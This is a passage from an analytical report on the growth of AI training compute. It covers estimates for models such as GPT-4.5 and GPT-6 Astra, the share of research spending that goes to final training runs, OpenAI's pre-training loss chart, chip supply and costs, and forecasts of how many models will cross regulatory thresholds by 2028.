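That is a plausible size for the largest models of early 2026, but every input is an assumption. Lowering utilisation to 30 per cent gives 9.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, almost the same as the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Training in 16-bit arithmetic halves the original total, as does using half as many chips. All three changes together give 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, less than Grok 3. The number of chips is the least certain input, because it depends on how much of its capacity a company committed to one model. The calculation can show only that a company could have trained a model of this size.

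A model trained with 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and released in April 2026 would have been only about a fifth below the line of 5× annual growth from Grok 4, so a single unmeasured run of that size would have kept the trend nearly intact until the spring. To stay on the line in September, a developer would have needed 3.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, or about 520,000 H100s for three months on the same assumptions. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre has the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s, so such a run may have been physically possible, but few companies could have done it.

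The chip shortage and the developers' own choices make a slowdown in 2025 likely, but whether it continued through 2026 is much less clear. The known record is best treated as a rough lower limit on training compute since Grok 3, and is not a suitable basis for fitting a new growth rate.

### How much compute GPT-4.5 used

Outsiders may know little about the training of even a prominent model such as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, with a low-precision grade. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI said it had better evidence about the cluster and the duration of training than about the number of operations, and assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. It based the cluster size partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona.

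These hardware assumptions imply far more compute than the listed figure. The table uses 16-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent utilisation for the first two rows.

| Basis | FLOP |
|---|---|
| 40,000 H100s for 90 days | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 100,000 H100s for 165 days | 5.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Half of a usual GPT generation, or ten times GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Epoch AI's list | 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

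The highest figure is almost nine times the lowest. Even the smallest cluster running for the shortest duration would produce as little as 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP only if utilisation were about 21 per cent, which is low for a large commercial run. The listed figure therefore looks too small, and about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP seems more likely. The third row is weaker evidence than the first two because it relies on OpenAI's habit of increasing compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT, which makes half a generation a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale.

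### Why GPT-5 probably used less

GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern of roughly hundredfold increases in training compute between GPT generations. A hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would have required about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI instead used less than it had for GPT-4.5, because extra money was better spent on post-training.

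Until around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Researchers then found ways to make post-training useful at a much larger scale, mainly by training models to reason through problems. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute was then at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and that with the new methods developers could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance.

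Its example starts with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training match the original performance, so the final run costs about a ninth as much. The tenfold saving in pre-training is estimated from limited data and varies between benchmarks, so the example illustrates the incentive but does not measure GPT-5.

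This explains why a smaller model could perform better, but OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and got a better model still. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training at scale requires many experiments, which take longer on a larger model, and people must first design suitable training tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been waiting for GPT-5 since 2023. Lower running costs may also have played a part, but Epoch AI gives this less weight because OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a cheaper one.

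GPT-4.5 had given OpenAI little reason to train a larger model. Josh You told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models, which he called "a big disaster" from the company's point of view.

The argument is indirect, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the exact numbers are uncertain, but OpenAI has since published data that fit it. In November 2026 the company released a chart of how well its base models, which have only been pre-trained, predict a fixed set of text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees little difference on the chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5 did about as well as the much newer GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.2 predicted text less well than GPT-4.5 despite better training methods, OpenAI very probably used less compute to pre-train GPT-5.2.

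#### The largest models and the best models

The switch to post-training also meant that the largest models were not always the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI, which gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 as examples. Growth of 5× a year over that period would have multiplied compute by 56. The largest models did grow at about that pace, but Transformer notes that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were both smaller.

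The trend in the largest training runs was a poor guide to the models most people were using in 2025. Even if the training compute of leading products stopped growing for a time, some developers may still have been training larger models.

#### Checking the forecast for GPT-6

Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. Tripling post-training compute adds only 2 per cent to the total when post-training takes 1 per cent of it, but doubles the total once post-training takes half. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months, a rate at which it would go from 1 per cent of pre-training compute to the same size in eight months. Epoch AI concluded that this growth could not last much more than a year and that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

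On current estimates, GPT-6 Astra used more training compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI had forecast. Its estimated 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is about 15 times the listed figure for GPT-4.5 and well above even the high hardware-based estimate for that model. Epoch AI also made the estimates, so they are not an independent check on its forecast, and an analyst who expects a bigger model may lean towards a bigger number when the evidence is thin. But even if GPT-4.5 used around 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the estimate for GPT-6 Astra would have to be several times too high to reverse the result.

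Epoch AI also suggested that training compute would return to its earlier growth trend, though perhaps not for long. This return has not been confirmed. A single model with more training compute than GPT-4.5 is compatible with growth much slower than 5× a year, because OpenAI had 19 months to build it.

### The final run as a share of research compute

Training compute excludes experiments and abandoned models. The few available figures show that this excluded compute is large, and at OpenAI its ratio to the compute of the final run seems to have changed. The trend in training compute matches the growth of total compute used in development only if that ratio stays constant.

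Journalists reported that OpenAI's 2024 accounts included $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the company spread that cost over two years, which makes it $2 billion and the total $5 billion. Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and Sora Turbo.

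For a long time, OpenAI was the only company whose research spending could be compared with the estimated cost of its models. Then two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their research spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared these figures with the estimated cost of each company's released models, allowing for a delay of one quarter between spending and release.

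| Company | Period | Research compute | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | about $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to work such as running small-scale trials, generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released. The pattern holds for three companies in two countries, and OpenAI's budget was more than 20 times that of either other company.

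The exact shares are uncertain. If OpenAI spread its research compute over four years instead of two, total spending would be $7 billion and the share about 7 per cent. OpenAI's figures come from documents it showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. Much of MiniMax's final-run total comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2 per cent, but that figure is too low because the research budget still includes the work on them. Z.ai's disclosure covers only computing services it bought from others, so its true share is probably lower than 12.3 per cent.

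Final runs' share of spending also differs from their share of operations. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and idle time between trials. If OpenAI's other research achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs' 9.6 per cent of spending would correspond to about 17.5 per cent of the FLOP. Final runs would still account for a minority of the FLOP unless the difference in utilisation was extreme.

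Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the frontier should have higher shares, since they can copy what works and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits that idea. Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, which MiniMax could have used to train its own models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether the idea is right.

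The trend depends on how final runs' share of research compute spending changes over time, and only OpenAI's figures give any indication of this. Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's research compute spending would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If all its final runs in 2025 had cost the same as those of 2024, their share would have fallen from 9.6 to 5.3 per cent. Chips also became cheaper per operation, so OpenAI's total research compute probably more than doubled in 2025, even though the final run of its flagship model shrank.

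GPT-6 Astra may have raised the share of total compute used for final training runs again, so there is no basis for assuming a steady decline. But compute for final runs and total compute can clearly follow different trends for a year or more, so slower growth in record training compute should not count as evidence that AI companies are doing less computation.

### What OpenAI's pre-training loss shows

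The base-model chart OpenAI published in November 2026 is the best new evidence in years about training at a leading company. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, released it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to argue that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text and base shared safety standards on that measure. He accepted that the chart would also show competitors where the company stood.

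The chart uses log-perplexity, another name for the loss in predicting the next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all the tokens in a text. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 50 per cent has a log-perplexity of 0.69, and one that always gives it 90 per cent has a log-perplexity of 0.11.

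METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to the data on the chart, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the shape of the fit, and METR has since given a range of four to ten times, according to the Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

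It is tempting to conclude that raw training compute also began to grow several times faster, but the scaling laws make this very unlikely as a full explanation. If the loss falls as a power of compute and nothing else changes, its yearly percentage fall is proportional to the logarithm of the compute growth factor. A fall seven times as fast then requires the old growth factor to the seventh power:

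*g*<sub>new</sub> = *g*<sub>old</sub><sup>7</sup>.

If OpenAI's pre-training compute had been growing 5× a year before 2026, it would have had to grow about 78,000× a year afterwards, which is impossible. If it had been growing only 1.5× a year, it would have had to grow 17× a year afterwards, or about fivefold over the seven months from February to September 2026. A company could grow that fast once, after a long pause, but could not sustain it.

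In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, also proposes a pause followed by a catch-up. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved its problems in early 2026 and applied its accumulated research and spare computing capacity in quick succession. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. gw does not claim to be certain of this account but argues that METR should have included it as the baseline explanation. The account fits the timing well, and it would mean that the sharp bend reflects an unusually flat period before 2026 as much as unusual speed afterwards.

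Better methods and data can lower the loss without more compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using combinations of publicly available datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. At a budget of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9× a year. They measured performance on fairly easy benchmarks instead of loss, and the budget was almost 100 million times smaller than GPT-6 Astra's, so the numbers may not apply to the largest models. The results do show that the choice of data alone can produce large gains.

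This is more of a concern for OpenAI's chart because the company measured the loss on its own code. A developer that puts more or better code into the training data will get a lower loss on that test with the same compute. Raschka mentions deciding how much code to include as an example of the routine work that may bring further gains.

The measurement itself may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI acknowledged using only a small amount of test data, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse at predicting the text. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the chart understates progress in the earlier, flat period and exaggerates the later acceleration.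 Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is unlikely, and a change in tokens around 2024 could not by itself explain a bend in 2026.

Data from other developers could help show whether the acceleration was general or a result of OpenAI's own history. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve on 4 December. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less distinctly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The difference favours the catch-up explanation, although the two companies used different test data, so their curves aren't directly comparable.

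Pre-training loss can also understate growth in training compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a company could multiply its total training compute through post-training without moving the loss curve. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. OpenAI's flat curve before 2026 is therefore good evidence of slow progress in pre-training, but much weaker evidence about the total compute used to train its models. OpenAI's chart plots loss only against date, and Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP.

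## Checking the trend against chips and budgets, and projecting it

Chip supply and budgets limit how much compute companies can use for training, so they offer a second way to check how fast it has grown, even when companies keep the size of their training runs secret. They can also be used to judge how long the growth can last. They allow several more years of fast growth, though it will probably be slower than before, because about a third of past growth came from making training runs longer.

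### The factors behind the growth

Training compute is the number of chips × their peak speed × the running time × utilisation, so the annual growth factors of these four quantities also multiply. If developers use 1.5 times as many chips each year, and each chip is 1.4 times as fast as the year before, compute grows 2.1× a year when running time and utilisation stay the same.

Grok 3, for example, used about 22 times as much training compute as GPT-4. Its training run used about four times as many chips (100,000 H100s against a reported 25,000 A100s), and each chip was 3.2 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, which together gives a factor of 12.7. Both runs lasted roughly 100 days, so training time doesn't explain the remaining factor of about 1.7. It could come from higher utilisation, 8-bit arithmetic or chips that xAI added during training.

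Epoch AI made the same calculation for models released since 2018 that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out. It fitted a separate trend to each factor and resampled the models 500 times to get the intervals.

| Factor | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 40% |
| Running time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
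| Peak speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |
| Product, for models with all three figures | 4.27× | 3.58–4.93× | – |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× | – |

Each share is the logarithm of the factor's growth rate divided by the sum of the three logarithms. The three separate rates multiply to 3.65×, less than the 4.17× for training compute, because different models lack different figures and so each rate is estimated from a different set of models. For models with all three figures, the product is 4.27×, which is not statistically significantly different from 4.17×.

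Utilisation is missing from the table because only 22 models had a figure for it. Among those models it rose about 1.1× a year, which would account for 7 per cent of the growth in training compute, but the interval is wide enough to include zero growth in utilisation.

The breakdown changes somewhat with the sample. In the top five models, the number of chips accounts for 48 per cent of the growth instead of 40. If the data start in 2017, chip speed grows 1.6× a year instead of 1.4×.

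A separate dataset supports the hardware part of the result. Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had grown 2.5× a year since 2019, close to the 2.4× given by multiplying the growth in chip numbers by the growth in chip speed.

### Why training runs cannot keep getting longer

Epoch AI found that training time has grown 1.4× a year since 2020 among language models that ranked in the top five by compute (90 per cent interval 1.3× to 1.5×, 38 models). If training runs took 100 days at the start, they would take almost eight years after a decade of growth at that rate. Developers would stop lengthening runs long before then, because a shorter run started later would produce a better model by the same date.

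*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post on LessWrong, sets out the simplest version of the argument. Suppose a developer has to finish by a fixed date *T* and buys all its chips when training starts, at date *S*. Performance per dollar, *H*, grows at a continuous rate *g*. The compute that each dollar buys is

*F* = (*T* − *S*) × *H*(*S*).

Starting later buys better chips but leaves less time to use them. Setting the derivative of *F* to zero gives the best length for the run:

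*T* − *S* = 1/*g*.

With *g* = 0.281 a year, an earlier estimate of hardware progress, the best length for a training run is about 43 months. Better algorithms make waiting more attractive, because a run that starts later can use them too. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, accounted for both kinds of progress and put the limit at 14 to 15 months.

Epoch AI's update assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware price-performance 1.35×. The continuous rates are the natural logarithms of these factors, so

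1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1 / 1.40 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

The interval is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because estimates of algorithmic progress range from 2× to 6× a year. If the trend since 2020 continues, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

The limit is soft. By the same formula, a run of twice the best length still gets 74 per cent as much effective compute per dollar, and one of three times the best length gets 41 per cent. The argument also depends on smooth progress and fixed hardware, but Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips during a run. A company with a good reason could therefore train for a year or more, though it would get less effective compute per dollar the longer it extended the run.

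Growth in the length of training runs may also have slowed already, since GPT-4 and Grok 3 took about the same time to train. In its 2025 forecast of the number of models, Epoch AI assumed that the largest runs would lengthen by only about 13 per cent a year, because competition pushes companies to release models often.

Dividing the total growth rate by the growth in running time gives the rate that would remain if runs stopped getting longer:

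- For frontier models since 2018, 4.17 / 1.53 ≈ 2.7× a year, a doubling every 8.3 months.
- For frontier language models since 2020, 5 / 1.4 ≈ 3.6× a year, a doubling every 6.5 months.

Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or by spreading one run across several sites. To keep training compute growing 5× a year without longer runs, they would have to increase the combined speed of the chips in a run 5× a year, about twice the historical growth of the leading supercomputers.

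### Growth in chips and spending

The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs have grown. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 set off a surge in sales. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

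The leading developers have expanded faster than the industry. Among them, only OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of its computing fleet over several years. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to H100-equivalents, a unit that Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* defines by a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. In this unit, OpenAI's fleet grew from 103,000 to 386,000 to 1.7 million, or about fourfold a year. Power only tripled each year, and more efficient chips account for the rest of the growth.

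Spending has grown at a similar pace. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. Anthropic spent close to $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Chip performance per dollar has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023, so tripling spending each year could buy about 4.5 times as much compute as the year before, and quadrupling it about 6 times as much. These figures are probably too high for 2026, because both companies rent most of their chips, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that hourly rental prices rose about 30 per cent as demand exceeded supply.

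The totals also include inference. OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and serving users in 2025, while research took a larger share in 2024. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI. If serving users takes a growing share, the compute available for training grows more slowly than the total. The spending figures are therefore compatible with training compute growing 4× to 5× a year, but they don't show that it did.

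The largest single sites have also grown faster than the world's supply. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3× a year. The largest is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by xAI's successor SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the 700,000 that Epoch AI's older summary gives for the largest site. In 8-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation, the whole site could perform about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in 100 days, about 11 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Existing hardware therefore allows much larger training runs than any known so far, if a company is willing to set aside that much of it.

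#### What the largest runs cost

Data on the cost of individual training runs go back further. Cottier and colleagues studied 45 models released up to the end of 2023 that had ranked in the top ten by compute. They estimated that the cost of energy and hardware depreciation during training had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.0× to 3.1×. When they used cloud rental prices instead, they estimated growth of 2.6× a year, and costs were about twice as high on average.

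The most expensive model in the study was GPT-4, at $40 million. Buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million, so a company needs far more money upfront than the cost assigned to the run. Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI has since superseded the 2.4× rate with an estimate that training costs grow 3.5× a year. At that rate, GPT-4's $40 million would become about $6 billion in four years, compared with $1.3 billion at 2.4×.

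Finance does not seem to be the immediate limit on compute growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders accepted the risk partly because Broadcom and Google, which profit from the deployment, agreed to cover some of the losses if the payments stopped. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic also grew from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).

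But spending cannot grow this fast for long. Anthropic was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI had committed about $50 billion for the year. If their spending grew 4× and 3× a year respectively for two more years, it would reach about $640 billion and $450 billion. The total would exceed the industry's current investment in AI chips and data centres, which is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 per cent of world output.

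### How one run can outgrow the supply of chips

A single training run uses a small share of the world's chips, so it can grow faster than the total by using a larger share. At the end of 2025, companies had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, assuming chips take one quarter to install. A run the size of Grok 4, completed in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, would have used 0.5 per cent of them in 8-bit arithmetic or 0.9 per cent in 16-bit.

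If the largest run grows 5× a year and the stock of chips 2.6×, the run's share of the stock grows by 5 / 2.6 ≈ 1.9× a year. OpenAI had about 11 per cent of the world's operating chips at the end of 2025. A run using half of them would have taken about 5.5 per cent of the stock, between 6 and 12 times Grok 4's share. At 1.9× a year, the largest run's share would take about three to four years to grow that much. A developer with a constant 11 per cent of the stock could therefore stay on the trend until around 2029, but by then it would be using half its chips to train one model, the proportion that Josh You called irresponsible.

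A developer can postpone the limit by increasing its share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers had less than half. If the top two together have 20 per cent and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's stock triples, their share grows by a third each year. It would then double in about two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five.

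After that, a developer's compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining 4× annual growth would then require the industry to more than double its investment every year, even with better chips, and thinks this is possible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

Since Grok 4, the known record for training compute has grown 1.7× a year, while the stock of chips has grown roughly 2.6× a year. The record run's share of that stock has therefore fallen, and a developer could raise the record sharply without coming near these limits.

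### How past projections turned out

The best-known failed projection is based on OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months. AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) and GPT-3 (May 2020) were about 31 months apart, or 9.2 doublings, so the trend implied a nearly 600-fold increase in compute. By the estimates available at the time, GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, so the projection was about 400 times too high.

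That verdict depends on Epoch AI's old estimate for AlphaGo Zero. The same growth rate applied to the newer estimate, 6.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, gives 3.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, very close to GPT-3. But on the newer figures, the largest model of that time was Google's 2016 translation system, not AlphaGo Zero, and a projection from that system is still 170 times too high.

Epoch AI tested its estimate that training compute grows 4× to 5× a year by projecting forward from GPT-3 and comparing the projections with later models. The table adds Grok 3 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out after that analysis.

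| Starting point | Growth rate | Model projected | Projection (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, old figure | Doubling every 3.4 months | GPT-3 | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| AlphaGo Zero, newer figure | Doubling every 3.4 months | GPT-3 | 3.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Google's translation system | Doubling every 3.4 months | GPT-3 | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
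| GPT-3 | 4–5× a year | GPT-4 | 1–3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| GPT-3 | 3.2–6.9× a year | GPT-4 | 0.8–7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| GPT-3 | 4–5× a year | Grok 3 | 2–6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| GPT-3 | 4–5× a year | GPT-6 Astra | 2–8 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

The close match for GPT-4 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the growth rate was fitted to data that included GPT-4. Projections from the rates that fit the data up to June 2020, 3.2× and 6.9× a year, also give a range that contains GPT-4's compute, but the top of that range is nine times the bottom.

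Grok 3 is a fairer test because Epoch AI published the growth rate nine months before the model came out. The projection was right for Grok 3, but it is two to eight times too high for GPT-6 Astra. A twofold gap is within the likely error of the estimate, but an eightfold one is not.

Insiders' predictions can also be wrong. Cottier and colleagues cite a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of all the models OpenAI announced in the year to March 2025 together cost about half that amount.

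### How many models will pass 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

Regulators need to know how large the biggest models will be and how many models a threshold will cover. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 used 10<sup>26</sup>. If training compute at the frontier grows 4.5× a year, the gap between the frontier and a fixed threshold widens tenfold every year and a half, and more and more ordinary models exceed the threshold.

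One of two forecasts from the spring of 2025, by Kumar and Manning, starts from the world's total AI compute. They assume that this total grows about 4.1× a year, and that training released models takes 40 per cent of it in 2025 and 2026 and 30 per cent after that. The largest model of each year is assumed to get between 5 and 50 per cent of the training compute. They divide the rest according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when each tenfold range of model size received about ten times as much compute in total as the range below it. Each range therefore contains roughly the same number of models.

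Epoch AI instead first projects the compute of the largest training run from investment, chip performance per dollar and running time, which together give growth of 4.6× a year. It then assumes the other models' compute will keep the same proportions to the largest run's as in the past, and counts the models above each threshold.

The table shows the median number of models above each threshold, with 90 per cent intervals for Kumar and Manning.

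| By the end of | Above 10<sup>25</sup>, Kumar and Manning | Above 10<sup>26</sup>, Kumar and Manning | Above 10<sup>26</sup>, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 2029 | – | – | 235 |

The forecasts agree fairly well until the end of 2026. After that, Kumar and Manning's forecast is lower, partly because they expect a smaller share of compute to go to training. In Epoch AI's alternative scenarios, the number of models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the end of 2029 is 61 if investment levels off and few companies stay near the frontier, and 528 if investment booms and spreads widely.

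Both teams tested their methods on earlier years. Kumar and Manning found that their intervals contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted the method to data from those same years. Epoch AI used only data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024, and was off by an average of five models across four thresholds. With data up to 2019, it was off by 8.5.

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and 22 more that might be, in line with Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of that year. Only two of the 33 had estimates above 10<sup>26</sup>: Grok 3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra have since passed that level. These four are far fewer than the 24 to 30 models forecast for the end of 2026, but Epoch's list stops in mid-2025 and about half of all notable models have no compute figure, so the shortfall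 does not show that the forecasts were wrong.

The forecasts are also probably too low for thresholds far below the frontier, because both count only notable models. In May 2025, at least 324 models were probably above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a compute estimate. By 2028, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could be as far behind the frontier as 10<sup>23</sup> was in May 2025, so the true number of models above it could be several times the forecast.

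Most of this growth would be avoided if the threshold rose with the training compute of the largest models. Kumar and Manning expect about 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028 to be within a factor of ten of the largest model's training compute. The number of models that a law would cover could differ from both forecasts, because some models are available only in other countries and companies that modify an existing model may have duties of their own.

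### Projecting the largest run to the end of 2028

A projection should combine uncertainty in the starting estimate with uncertainty in the growth rate, and the result should then be checked against the available hardware. The steps below do this for the highest known estimate of training compute at the end of 2028.

1. **Choose the starting point.** GPT-6 Astra used about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and came out in September 2026, 2.25 years before the target date. An error of a factor of three either way, or 0.48 orders of magnitude, is the narrowest that Epoch AI assigns to any entry in its database, so it may be optimistic here.

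2. **Choose a range of growth rates.** A central rate of 3.5× a year is about what remains of the language-model trend if runs stop getting longer. A 90 per cent range of 2× to 6× extends from just above the pace since Grok 4 to the top of Epoch AI's interval for frontier language models. In logarithms this is 0.54 ± 0.24 orders of magnitude a year.

3. **Allow for uneven progress.** The record stood still for 14 months after Gemini 1.0 Ultra and then rose ninefold at once. Another factor of three either way is a reasonable allowance for the target date falling just before or just after such a jump.

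4. **Extrapolate in logarithms.** The starting figure is 10<sup>26.97</sup>, so the central projection is

   26.97 + 2.25 × 0.54 ≈ 28.2, or about 1.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP.

5. **Combine the errors.** The growth rate contributes 2.25 × 0.24 = 0.54 orders of magnitude. If the three errors are independent, the total is

   √(0.48<sup>2</sup> + 0.54<sup>2</sup> + 0.48<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 0.87,

   a factor of about 7.4. The 90 per cent range is therefore 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> to 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP.

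6. **Check the hardware and the cost.** In 8-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation, the central projection needs 2.3 million H100-equivalents for 100 days, or 860,000 for nine months. Colossus 2 already has 1.5 million. At $2 per H100-hour the run would cost about $11 billion, a little over a quarter of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year.

The upper end of the range is harder to reach. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Training on the whole site for nine months would use about 7 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, so a larger run would need a bigger site or several sites working together. Capping the range at what Hyperion could supply makes it 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> to 7 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP.

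The growth rate is the assumption most open to dispute. The next table shows the projection for other rates, without the additional errors.

| Growth per year | Source of the rate | End of 2028 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | Known record since Grok 4 | 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 2.7× | Frontier since 2018, without longer runs | 9 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 3.5× | Central assumption | 1.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
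| 4.2× | Frontier since 2018 | 2.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
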